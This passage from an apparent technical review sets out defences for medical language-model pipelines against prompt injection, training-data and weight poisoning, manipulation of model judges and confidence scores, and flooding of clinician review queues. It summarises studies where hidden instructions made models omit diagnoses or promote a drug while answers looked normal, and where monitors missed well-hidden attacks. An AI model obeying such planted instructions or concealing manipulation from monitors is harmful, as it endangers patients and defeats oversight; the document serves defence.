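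The most obvious defence is to separate instructions from data. A program removes invisible text, marks where each document begins and ends, and tells the model to treat everything between the marks as material to examine. This can only lower the risk because, as David C's post explained, a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

The defences in *MPIB* had mixed results. Telling Qwen2.5-72B to rank its system instructions above retrieved text reduced serious harm caused by planted documents from 7.8% to 1.6%, or from five cases to one. But similar wording raised the harm caused by altered questions from 76% to 87% for Llama 3.1 8B. Having a small model rewrite each question to remove suspicious commands reduced serious harm from altered questions for all 13 models, though never below 50.7%.

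A builder can also limit what a misled validator can do. If the validator has no tools and can only return one of a few fixed labels, a hidden instruction can't make it send data or change a record, though it could still make the validator pass a wrong answer. An ordinary program reads the label and flags the answer if the label is missing or malformed.

Keeping the hostile text away from the validator is safer still. In this design, the validator receives the individual claims, the relevant facts from the patient's record, and passages from an evidence source that the generator's search can't alter. It never receives the patient's message or the web pages that the generator used. Suppose the woman taking apixaban uploads a leaflet with a hidden instruction, and the generator's answer includes the claim that ibuprofen is safe for her. The validator receives only that claim, the entry for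 apixaban on her medication list, and the drug reference's warning.

Hostile text can still reach the model that splits the draft into claims, because the generator may have copied part of a hostile instruction into the draft. A claim that contains a command instead of a medical statement should therefore trigger a flag. The patient's record can also contain hostile text, so the program should pass on structured entries, such as drug names and doses, instead of free-text notes.

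Omissions are the larger problem. In the cancer study, the attack made the model leave out the tumour. A validator that sees only the answer's claims can't detect this, and one that compares the answer with the scan has to read the scan containing the hidden instruction. A service could run both kinds and release an answer only if both pass it, though this would cause more false alarms. An instruction in the scan might then mislead the validator that reads the scan but would not reach the one that sees only claims.

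None of the three injection studies tested a validator with separate inputs. The closest evidence comes from *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, which used false medical passages instead of hidden instructions. A generator that relied on the passages answered 54.7% of the questions correctly. A second model checked answers using only the question, so the false passages could not affect it, and reached 85.9%. But on questions about research papers, with genuine and useful passages, the same checker scored 46.9%, compared with 69.7% for the generator that used them. Ignoring the retrieved documents is therefore a good defence only if the validator has another source of evidence.

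### Monitoring the model's internal state

A manipulated answer may look normal, so Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for traces of the manipulation inside the generator. While the generator runs, it holds lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has processed so far. A second model, the verbaliser, turns these numbers into sentences, which Hauke and colleagues call the generator's thoughts. The verbaliser's developers trained it together with a third model that has to reconstruct the numbers from the sentences alone, which pushes the verbaliser to include the important information.

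They gave Gemma-3-27B hospital discharge letters and medical images containing hidden instructions, either to leave out the patient's disease or to recommend a particular blood pressure drug. A judge model, which did not see the original input, then checked Gemma's verbalised thoughts and its answer separately for signs of manipulation. The ranges in the table cover two ways of delivering the instruction.

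| What the instruction demanded | Material | Caught from the thoughts | Caught from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the disease | 50 letters | 90–98% | 2–4% |
| Leave out the disease | 19 images | 79–95% | 21–32% |
| Recommend the drug | 50 letters | 14–78% | 0–24% |
| Recommend the drug | 19 images | 79–95% | 21–53% |

Two physicians who read the answers also flagged almost none of the omissions, so sending these answers to a clinician would have helped only if the clinician had also read the letter. In one case the thoughts described "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", while the answer was a bland reassurance with nothing for the judge to flag.

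The method did worst on the best-hidden attack. With one way of delivering the instruction in letters, all 50 answers recommended the drug without mentioning any instruction, and the attack could be detected from the thoughts in only 14% of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the judge flagged 12% of the attacked cases and 12% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. Someone promoting a drug would want this kind of attack. The drug was a real treatment for high blood pressure, so a validator that checks claims against a drug reference might find nothing false either.

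False alarms could also add many cases to the review queue. On Gemma, the judge flagged 0–5% of clean inputs when it read the thoughts. At Llama's rate of 12%, the invented service would get up to 1,200 extra flags a day, almost doubling its queue. Hauke and colleagues also cite another evaluation's concern that such sentences may reflect information in the verbaliser rather than in the monitored model. For a hospital that runs its own model and can read its activations, the method is a promising extra check against omissions.

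### When the evidence is false

A validator can follow its instructions perfectly and still pass a dangerous answer if its evidence is false. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to absurd evidence. They took 203 questions from medical reviews about whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome in the attached trials. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models could always answer "uncertain".

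With the trials, the models mostly answered as if a bowling ball or mustard gas were a normal treatment, whereas without them they were sometimes doubtful. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the outputs showed no sign that anything was wrong. Prompting the models to be sceptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. In one small model, the internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a real treatment after about six mentions.

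The models arguably did what the question asked, since it began with "Given these studies", and Mo and colleagues accept that following the supplied evidence is usually desirable. A validator likewise has to decide whether the supplied evidence implies a claim, so if that evidence is a false trial showing that heroin helps, the correct answer is yes. A pipeline therefore needs a separate check of whether the evidence is credible.

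Mo and colleagues tried such a check by having Gemini 2.5 Flash look for implausible or dangerous evidence and giving its warnings to two small models along with the trials. The small models became slightly more uncertain but still tended to accept the evidence. Asking them to answer from memory before they read the trials had a similarly small effect. In both cases, the model that had read the false evidence still made the decision. An ordinary program could instead act on the warning by removing the passage or sending the answer to a clinician. This seems the better design, but the study did not test it.

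A real attacker would choose a more believable falsehood than one about mustard gas. The planted passages in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* include excerpts from outdated guidelines, reversed contraindications and confusions between similar diseases. Human medical reviewers judged 93.9% of the planted texts both plausible and supportive of the wrong answer. The false passages reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 33.3% in models that simply trusted them. When the falsehood was in a chain of reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 59.1%.

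Poisoned training data can affect a validator even if its evidence source contains no false documents. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. Artsi and colleagues report that harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from earlier security research that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model, regardless of the size of the training set. In their example, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a set of a million, or 0.025%. A generator and a validator trained on the same poisoned web pages may both repeat the falsehood.

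Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph screen avoids this problem, but many knowledge graphs come from programs that extract relations from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether someone could use a language model to corrupt such a graph. A promoter who can get a paper into the collection might influence the validator's evidence without breaking into any system. Trial registries have a similar weakness because trial sponsors write the records.

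### Signed and versioned evidence

A digital signature lets a hospital check that nobody has changed a file since the publisher released it. The publisher of a drug reference runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one character changes. The publisher then signs the code with a secret key. The hospital computes the code from its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one. If the check fails, the validator should keep using the last verified version and alert someone.

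Version numbers limit the damage when false information still gets into the evidence. Suppose someone with a valid key falsifies the apixaban entry, and the invented service answers 50 questions a day about apixaban and painkillers. If staff discover the change after 30 days, about 1,500 people may have received advice based on it. If the service stored the evidence version with every answer, it can find those people and correct the advice.

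A signature only shows where a file came from. It doesn't reveal a publisher's mistake, a fraudulent trial or an outdated guideline, and it can't authenticate pages from an open web search. For high-risk topics, a hospital could limit the validator to a small set of signed sources and require a second person to approve each change. The set will then lag behind new research and cover fewer claims.

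The validator's files need the same protection. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) was enough to insert false medical facts, a result the researchers confirmed with 1,025 of them. The model still did well on other biomedical tasks, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the change. Goh and colleagues advise hospitals to obtain a verifiable record of where an open model came from and any changes made since. They also cite research showing that hidden behaviours can survive the usual safety training, so a hospital can't rely on retraining to fix a suspect model. Anyone who trains a validator, as with MedVAL, also has to protect the training examples, since poisoned fine-tuning is one of the two threats that *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten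 medical large language models* examines.

### Deciding when to trust a passage

Even genuine sources can contain false or outdated passages, so a system may need to assess each passage. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* describes a router that does this for multiple-choice questions. The system produces five candidate answers. One, the direct answer, comes from the model's memory alone. The others use the retrieved passage, a review of the reasoning, a second model, or a comparison of the passage with the model's knowledge. A separate model assesses whether the evidence is trustworthy. The router then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and keeps the direct answer unless another is clearly better.

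| Method | Questions with false passages | Questions about research papers, with genuine passages | Weakest result across seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | 86.4% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Always use the passage | 54.7% | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| InstructRAG, an earlier method | 91.1% | 72.2% | 54.6% |
| Router | 88.1% | 70.5% | 69.2% |

InstructRAG did slightly better than the router on both tests in the table but, unlike the router, it failed badly on questions with false reasoning. The router needs about 5.8 model calls per question, and on the four poisoned tests it still changed 4.0% to 12.9% of initially correct answers into wrong ones.

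Much of the protection depends on the model that assesses the evidence, which detected 92% to 93% of the poisoned material. When it labels a retrieved passage trustworthy, the router must choose an answer based on the evidence and skips its usual safety test, so an attacker who can mislead that one model gets past the main safeguard. The router was also trained on the same seven kinds of attack used in the test, so a new kind might work better.

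A validator could use the same judgement more cautiously, with the service sending the answer to a clinician when a passage looks untrustworthy instead of relying on the model's memory, which may not include a new drug or a recent warning. If this check wrongly rejected the evidence for 5% of the answers that now pass, clinicians would receive about 440 more flags a day.

### What CHECK's disagreements could reveal

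CHECK flags possible contamination when the database contradicts an answer that the classifier accepts. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues therefore call it the first method to protect against data poisoning. Their results don't include a test with a poisoned model or database, so its protection against poisoning is still a hypothesis.

CHECK's rules do make it possible to work out what should happen in different attacks:

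| Where the falsehood is | Evidence check | Classifier | CHECK's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of the generator and of the classifier's models | Hallucination | Fact | Possible contamination |
| Training data of the generator only | Hallucination | Probably hallucination | Hallucination |
| Database, and the generator repeats it | Fact | Probably hallucination | Possible error of reasoning |
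| Database, and the generator answers correctly | Hallucination | Probably fact | Possible contamination |
| Both the training data and the database | Fact | Fact | Accurate |

In four of the five cases, CHECK does not simply release the answer, which is an advantage over a single check. But if someone has poisoned the database, CHECK's explanation can lead a reviewer to look for faulty reasoning or bad training data and leave the false entry in place. Reviewers should therefore compare the database entry with its original source whenever the two checks disagree.

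Most disagreements will also have innocent causes. The 28 or so hallucinations that the classifier missed in the clinical trial test would all have counted as possible contamination, although nobody had poisoned anything. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but twenty in a week about the same drug, soon after a database update, would be much stronger evidence.

### Answers that manipulate the judge

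An attacker can also target the validator through the answer itself, using wording that makes a model judge approve the answer or give false reasons for its verdict. Li and colleagues cite success rates of 90.8% to 98.9% against general-purpose model judges and note that the literature contains no tests specific to clinical use. The cancer study's test of its supervisor is similar, but the hostile text was in the input, not in the answer under review.

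In a medical pipeline, the attacker first has to get the wording into the generator's draft. A rule requiring exact quotations could make this easier, because the generator must copy text from a document straight into the answer. The quotation check is still useful, but the documents should come from sources the hospital has approved.

Attackers can also target the retrieval step. Li and colleagues point out that programs that rank documents, filter outputs or route questions also act as judges, but developers rarely test them as judges. If an attacker pushes the drug reference's warning about apixaban far enough down the ranking, the validator never receives it and reports a coverage gap instead of a contradiction. This is another reason to send coverage gaps on dangerous topics to a clinician.

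A validator from a different model family helps less against attacks than against accidental errors. Li and colleagues cite a kind of attack on judge models that also worked on other model families 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. If those figures held in a medical pipeline, a validator from another family would stop between a third and a half of such attacks. In the thalidomide experiment, the same kind of hidden instruction worked on models from three companies in nearly every run. A validator from a different family is therefore most useful when it also reads different text from the model it checks.

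Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current model with its previous versions and with models from other vendors, and having people investigate when the models' answers differ. This could reveal poisoning that arrived with an update, because the older versions would lack it, but not a falsehood that all the models had learned. Abtahi and colleagues describe the proposal as unvalidated and have not worked out its cost.

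Checks that don't involve a language model are the hardest to manipulate in this way. A program that looks up apixaban and ibuprofen in an interaction database can't follow instructions. It can still fail if a model extracts the wrong drug names from the draft, or if the database is wrong. For the few errors that could kill a patient, it makes sense to let such a lookup block an answer by itself and to prevent any model from overruling it.

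## Protecting the review threshold and the review queue

Suppose the validator wrongly passes the claim that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban. A low confidence score could still send the answer to a pharmacist, so an attacker who wants it to reach the patient must also raise that score. An attacker who wants to disrupt the service instead lowers the scores of correct answers. Clinicians then spend time reviewing answers that need no correction, patients wait longer, and tired reviewers miss more errors.

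### Moving the confidence score

An attacker could make a wrong answer look certain in different ways, depending on what the score measures. A hidden instruction that changes the answer could also tell the model to state high confidence. Semantic entropy falls to 0 if all ten sampled answers repeat the same planted passage. An attacker could raise a score like iatroX's, which is based on how well the retrieved text matches the question, by planting a document that closely matches the question. These are inferences from how the scores work, not measured attacks.

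The opposite attack makes a model look less certain. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried changes to prompts that were meant to preserve their meaning and kept those that lowered the model's stated confidence. An attacker needs only to send prompts and read the scores. The attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%, and in the worst case they changed every answer that had been right. Most of the defences they tried had little effect or made things worse. The tests included medical exam questions, but newer models have replaced all four models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models).

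If a model's stated confidence normally averages about 95, a 30% cut would lower it to about 66. A service with a threshold of 80 would then flag most of its answers. Any answers that the attack had made wrong would at least go to a clinician because of their low scores.

Obadinma and Zhu also attacked the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to every question. Changing one patient's question affects only that question, but changing the system prompt could lower the scores of every later user, so a hospital should protect it as carefully as its evidence source. Some of the attacks used ordinary typing mistakes, which suggests that a patient who types badly could get more flags even without an attacker. A builder can check for this by scoring the same questions with and without misspellings.

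The attacks work by trying many variants and reading the score each time, so a service shouldn't show users the score. Even with the score hidden, users of the invented service can tell which side of the threshold an answer fell on, because a passed answer arrives in 18 seconds and a flagged one in about six minutes.

### Misrouting in learning to defer

Most of the theory about these attacks comes from learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases which ones an expert handles better. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, study a version in which the model and the experts are fixed and only a router learns. For each case $x$, the router scores every possible decision-maker and picks the highest. The attacker replaces $x$ with a slightly altered case $x'$, where

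$$\|x'-x\| \le \gamma$$

The left side is the size of the change, and $\gamma$ is the largest change allowed. For a medical image, the change is a small alteration to the pixels.

Untargeted misrouting is an attempt to send a case to anyone except the best decision-maker. In targeted misrouting, the attacker chooses who should receive it. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who is paid per case and whose partner diverts extra cases to them. An attacker could also use targeted misrouting to overload an expert.

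Their defence, called SARD, adds a penalty to the router's training. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{routing}} + \nu \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\gamma} \|\Delta(x')-\Delta(x)\|$$

The first term is low when the router picks a good decision-maker. $\Delta(x)$ is the list of gaps between the router's scores, so the second term measures how far the worst permitted change could move those gaps. The constant $\nu$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy on unaltered cases.

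The researchers tested SARD on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with three simulated experts. They deliberately made one expert weak, and the attacker knew this.

| Attack | Accuracy, standard router | Accuracy, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

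SARD helps most where the attack does the most damage, but it lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there is no attack, which is a large loss for a service that rarely faces this kind of attack.

SARD also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Under certain assumptions, including that the models are flexible enough to represent the best solution,

$$\text{excess loss under attack} \le \epsilon_0 + c\,\epsilon_1$$

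The excess loss is the gap between the system's loss under attack and the lowest loss any such system could achieve. The term $\epsilon_0$ is how far the main model falls short of the best possible one, $\epsilon_1$ is how far the router's training loss remains above its minimum, and $c$ is a constant. Good training therefore leads towards the best achievable router, but that router may still be poor. Accuracy under untargeted attack was only 49.8%.

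The guarantee covers only the router, and only changes no larger than $\gamma$. It also assumes that altering the case doesn't change the model's or the experts' answers. A hidden instruction in a referral letter breaks these conditions, because it isn't a small numerical change and can alter the generator's answer as well as the routing.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the model's answers stay the same under attack. It studies systems like Mozannar and Sontag's, in which one model learns both to answer and to defer, so an attack can change the diagnosis as well as the routing. The tests include DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven diagnostic classes.

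| Attack on the skin images | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| Untargeted | 30.8% | 71.1% |
| Towards a randomly chosen diagnosis or expert | 27.1% | 80.7% |

Without an attack, the defence lowers performance here by only 1.6 points, compared with about 7 points on a set of ordinary photographs. This is the only medical data in the two studies, and no clinician took part. Each of the three simulated experts was right 85% of the time on three randomly assigned classes and guessed on the rest. Real dermatologists' mistakes are less regular, so the results are better evidence of the model's weakness than of how a clinic would perform.

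The attacker in these tests could also calculate how each pixel affected the model's decision, which normally requires a copy of the model. A hospital that uses a publicly available model should assume that attackers have a copy.

Robust training takes much more computing than ordinary training because the developer has to search for a harmful change for every possible action. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps per search, it takes $1 + AT$ times as much. The skin system has ten actions (seven diagnoses and three experts), so with ten steps per search, training would take 101 times as much computing. That may be acceptable for a small image model but would be too much for a large language model.

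### Fewer errors, but worse warnings

Many services don't have several experts to choose from and only need to decide whether to release an answer. They need a model that resists attack and gives a high uncertainty score when an attack succeeds. The usual defence, adversarial training, uses attacked images with the correct labels as training examples. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing forms of this defence under the same conditions and found that better accuracy didn't reliably bring better uncertainty scores.

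One newer method, IKL-AT, averaged 69.90% accuracy over normal and attacked photographs, compared with 68.05% for basic adversarial training. But it scored slightly worse, 8.00 against 7.85, on a measure of how many errors a system would release, averaged over all possible thresholds. The model made fewer mistakes but ranked them less well, so more of them would have been released without review. Accuracy alone would not have shown this small difference.

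The scores were also of limited use under attack. With the threshold set so that 5% of accepted answers were wrong, three of the strongest existing methods could accept answers for only 18% to 26% of the attacked images. A service using these methods would have to send at least 74% of the attacked images to a clinician to keep its error rate that low.

Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, a method in which the model outputs an amount of evidence for each class. The system adds 1 to each amount to get $\alpha$, then divides each $\alpha$ by their sum to get the class probabilities. If the evidence for three classes is 17, 0 and 0, the values of $\alpha$ are 18, 1 and 1, and the first class gets a probability of 90%. The uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities.

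Training then penalises the model when a small change to the image moves the logarithms of the $\alpha$ values. If none of them moves by more than $\rho$, each probability $p$ can change to a new value $p'$ only within the limits

$$e^{-2\rho} \le \frac{p'}{p} \le e^{2\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.1, a probability of 60% stays between 49% and 73%. A case far from the review threshold would then stay on the same side, but a close one could still cross. The training makes large shifts less likely but can't ensure that $\rho$ is small for a new image.

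EV-AT reached 71.8% accuracy and a release-error score of 6.52, compared with 70.3% and 7.68 for the best existing method. In a separate test, removing the penalty on movement reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%, so expressing the output as evidence gives little protection by itself. The tests used small everyday photographs and no medical images.

*One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) examines attacks on automated guardrails, which allow or block an AI system's actions. The attacked decisions did not look uncertain, so reviewing the least confident 10% cut failures only from 60% to 54%. Reviewing a random 10% would have done about as well, because it would have caught about a tenth of the failures, or 6 percentage points.

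A review threshold therefore helps catch answers the system is unsure about, but passing it is only weak evidence that an answer hasn't been manipulated. If an attacker has made a wrong answer look certain, a stricter threshold mostly sends clinicians other people's answers. This is another reason to have clinicians review every answer on the most dangerous topics. On other topics, a random audit can still find manipulated answers.

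### How few flags fill the queue

Making answers look doubtful is an easier way to do harm, because the attacker doesn't need to control what any answer says. The invented service's twelve reviewers can handle 1,440 flagged answers a day and already receive 1,280. An attacker who gets another 160 flagged, just 1.6% of the service's daily answers, uses up the reviewers' spare capacity, and waits become much longer even before that point.

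| Extra flags a day | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 1.8 minutes |
| 80 | 94% | 4.7 minutes |
| 120 | 97% | 11 minutes |
| 160 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |
| 320 | Over 100% | 160 answers left at the end of the day |

If the attacker knows a kind of question that always triggers a flag, 160 questions are enough. Otherwise the attacker can send about 1,250 ordinary questions and rely on the validator's false alarms, since the service flags 12.8% of ordinary answers.

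Reducing false alarms is an unusually good defence because it leaves more room in the review queue and makes each ordinary question less likely to trigger a flag. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%, the service would have only 800 flags on a normal day, leaving room for 640 more. The attacker would then need about 8,000 questions to fill that room.

Reviewers can try to handle a flood of flags by working faster. With 320 extra flags, they would have 3.6 minutes per answer instead of the usual 4. The extra flags add no real errors for them to catch, so any loss of care does harm with no offsetting benefit. If their catch rate fell from 70% to 60%, 32 more errors a day would reach patients.

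Some evidence suggests that this happens to real reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A queue can also fill without an attacker. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to drafting with AI.

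Turan simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who grew tired let the malicious one through 40% of the time. Sending only 26% of routine actions kept the attacker's success at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that the reviewer still grew tired, and by about 250 the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, the maximum the simulation allowed.

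The defence gives the reviewer more time by requiring a higher risk score before the guard triggers a review, so some dangerous actions may go through without anyone seeing them. Where it can, a medical service would do better to reduce false alarms with a more accurate validator than to raise the threshold.

### Overloading the checks

An attacker can also target the programs that run before a clinician reviews the question. If the service gives doubtful questions 12 extra runs, each of an attacker's doubtful questions takes 13 runs, compared with the usual average of 5.8. At 2 cents a run, 10,000 such questions would cost the service $2,600.

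The larger danger is that a slow validator could overload the clinicians if the service flags every answer whose check times out. If an attacker slowed the validator enough to make it time out on 2% of the answers that now pass, clinicians would receive 174 more flags, which is more than they have spare capacity to review.

False evidence can have the same effect. Suppose 300 answers a day concern a common painkiller, and someone plants an entry in the drug reference that contradicts the correct advice. The validator would flag about 260 sound answers that it used to pass. Because these flags would all concern one drug, a service that groups flags by drug and evidence version could find the false entry, restore the old version and recheck the whole group at once.

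Running the validator on separate computing resources, with a spending limit for each user, makes these attacks harder. A single limit for the whole service would also cap the bill, but an attacker could use it up and leave everyone else's answers unchecked. With either limit, the service should hold questions that exceed it rather than release unchecked answers.

### Operators who feign uncertainty

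The operator of the service may be the one manipulating the uncertainty score. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model remains accurate. A person refused because "the system was unsure" has little reason to suspect manipulation, because the explanation sounds responsible.

A company that renews prescriptions online and loses money on patients with a rare disease could train its model to report 60% confidence for these patients, even though 95% of its answers about them are right. The company would then refuse them or leave them waiting for a clinician, under rules that don't mention the disease.

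Rabanser's defence combines a calibration audit with verifiable inference. If the model reports 60% confidence on each of 200 test cases from these patients but gets 190 right, the audit finds a 35-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap would be smaller if the model were really uncertain, because it would be wrong more often. Verifiable inference uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the answers came from the audited model without revealing the model itself. This stops the company from using a different model after the audit.

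An audit that checks only the average calibration gap can miss the problem. If the affected patients make up 2% of the test cases and the model is well calibrated for everyone else, the average gap is only 0.7 points. The auditor therefore needs enough cases from each group and shouldn't let the company choose them. Even a good audit covers only the model's score, and the company could still refuse the same patients through a separate rule, so a regulator would also need to compare refusals and waiting times between groups.

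### Mapping the weak points

Attackers can also target human review without manipulating the score. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats human oversight as a new attack surface and applies threat modelling to it. The method has four steps: diagramming how data moves through the system, listing the threats, choosing a protection for each, and checking for gaps.

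Their diagram connects the reviewers to the AI system, its users, the software that supports the review, the reviewers' managers and an outside advisory board. Users can send complaints directly to reviewers, so a batch of false complaints could use up reviewers' time without changing any confidence scores. Because managers send the reviewers instructions, a forged instruction to clear the queue faster could also lower the quality of every review.

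For the second step, Ditz and colleagues use a standard list of six threats known by its initials as STRIDE. Applied to the invented service, it might look like this:

| Threat | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, or posing as someone else | An outsider approves answers from a stolen reviewer account | A second login step for reviewers |
| Tampering | An insider changes the review threshold | Two people approve every change |
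| Repudiation, or denying an action | A reviewer denies having approved a dangerous answer | A log that reviewers can't edit |
| Information disclosure | A leaked file reveals which answers pass | Restricted access to scores |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the queue | Limits for each sender |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient's account gains the power to release answers | Separate patient and staff systems |

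The study also covers the reviewers, who need enough information to judge an answer, the power to intervene, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Flooding the queue can tire reviewers and weaken their control, while threats or bribery can turn them against the service. Confidence scores would not reveal a bribed reviewer. Having a second, randomly chosen reviewer check the most dangerous answers would make bribery harder but double the cost of reviewing them.

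### Limits for each sender

The simplest defence against flooding is to limit how much reviewer time one sender can use. If each account is limited to three flagged answers a day, an attacker needs 54 accounts to cause 160 flags a day. The limit should count flags rather than questions, because a passed answer uses no reviewer time.

Some questions also take much longer to review than others. Naito proposes estimating the work from features that a program can count, before anyone judges the content. A patent application with fifty claims and eighty references takes far more work than one with three claims. A medical service could count the claims in the draft, the patient's medicines and the pages of uploaded records. Patients with several illnesses would then use up their allowance first, although they may need the review most. The service could raise the limit for patients whose records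 show that they need more reviews.

A submission limit does little if one person can open 54 accounts with 54 email addresses. Identity-bound submission ties each account to a verified person. Naito suggests a version in which people who exceed the limit can still submit after a wait, which is tied to their identity so that they can't avoid it by opening a new account. He presents this mainly to show that such a system is possible, and he lists ethical concerns that include privacy, errors in the estimated workload, delayed access and unequal burdens.

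These drawbacks are more serious in medicine than in patent applications. Some people will not ask about HIV, abortion or drug use under their own name, and others have no accepted identity document. A carer may need to ask questions on behalf of several relatives from one account. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone ask general questions anonymously and require identification only for services that use the patient's record, such as prescriptions. An attacker could still flood the anonymous service, so it should have its own reviewers or give only answers that need no review.

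Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from his argument, because the hospital controls how many cases it takes. A public chatbot is closer to his subject, since anyone can send it questions. For such services he also calculates how long spare capacity lasts if the workload grows steadily. Without new staff, the number of years is

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $s$ is capacity divided by the current workload and $g$ is the workload's yearly growth. The invented service has an $s$ of 1.125, so at 30% growth its spare capacity lasts about five months. Doubling the number of reviewers would add about 2.6 years. Hiring alone therefore doesn't solve the problem if growth continues, although a limit that turns patients away has a cost that this formula ignores.

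### Urgent queues and reserved reviewers

Limits won't stop every flood of flags, so the service also has to decide which flags to review first. Suppose 128 of the usual 1,280 flags are urgent, and an attacker adds 320 routine ones. The table compares three ways to use the same twelve reviewers.

| Arrangement | Average wait for an urgent answer | Routine answers left at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
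| One queue, in order of arrival | About 27 minutes | About 147, plus about 13 urgent ones |
| One queue, urgent answers first | About 22 seconds | 160 |
| Two reviewers reserved for urgent answers | 1.6 minutes | 272 |

Putting urgent answers first in a shared queue works best. Reserving two reviewers for urgent answers leaves them idle for almost half the day while routine answers pile up. On a normal day, it also raises the average wait for routine answers from 1.8 to 8.6 minutes.

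Reserved reviewers may still be worthwhile if fatigue is a serious problem. Each would see 64 answers a day and none of the flood, while everyone else worked without a break. A service could also rotate the role so that each reviewer spends part of the day on urgent cases.

Both arrangements fail if an attacker can make questions look urgent, which is easy when the program looks only for words such as "chest pain". Where possible, the service should also use facts that the sender can't easily change, such as a verified medication list. It can't require such evidence for every emergency, because a new patient with chest pain may have no record. Anyone who reports a possible emergency should get immediate directions to emergency care, without waiting in the queue.

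Spare staff are the most direct protection and the most expensive. Keeping two more reviewers on duty would cost $1,920 a day and raise the number of extra flags the service can absorb from 160 to 400. Calling in extra staff only during a flood would be cheaper, but they might arrive after the flood has peaked.

### When the queue is full

Before the first flood, the service should write a rule for flagged answers that nobody has time to review. If it releases them unreviewed, the 160 left over after a flood of 320 would contain about 32 errors, assuming the flood was spread evenly over the day. If it holds them, about 128 genuine patients would have to wait until the next day.

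Releasing flagged answers when the queue is full also lets an attacker combine the two kinds of attack. Someone who wants a wrong answer released could fill the queue first and then send the question that produces it. This also works if the service automatically loosens its threshold when reviewers fall behind. The service should therefore hold flagged answers for review even when the queue is full.

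For routine questions, the service can tell patients that it has no answer today and give them the number of a pharmacist or clinic. For urgent ones, it can send the short message that clinicians wrote in advance and call an on-duty doctor. In both cases, the service should tell patients that a person has not yet reviewed their question, so that they don't take the lack of a reply as a sign that nothing is wrong. These measures make the service less convenient during an attack and pass some work to clinics that may already be busy, so the operator should agree the arrangement with the clinics beforehand.

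## Testing the pipeline and monitoring it in use

The invented service assumes that its validator flags 80% of faulty answers and that clinicians catch 70% of the errors they see. A real service has to measure these figures before it opens and keep measuring them afterwards. Testing each part before the whole pipeline helps, because a failure of the whole doesn't show which part needs repair.

| Stage | Test material | Main measure |
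|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | Real local questions, answered without any checks | Faulty answers per thousand, by severity |
| Validator | Sound answers, and copies with planted errors | Share of errors flagged at each severity, and false alarms |
| Review threshold | Local cases with known answers | Coverage and selective risk |
| Reviewers | Ordinary flagged answers mixed with seeded errors | Errors corrected, sound answers spoiled, minutes per review |
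| Whole pipeline | Local questions under ordinary and hostile conditions | Harmful answers released per thousand questions, and delay |

### Testing the parts

The first test should use questions that the service's own patients ask. Goh and colleagues recommend locally representative cases, such as triage examples that match a department's usual mix of patients. If a model passes the checks on its origin but fails the clinical tests, they advise hospitals to investigate it, not just reject it, because the failure may be a sign of hidden tampering.

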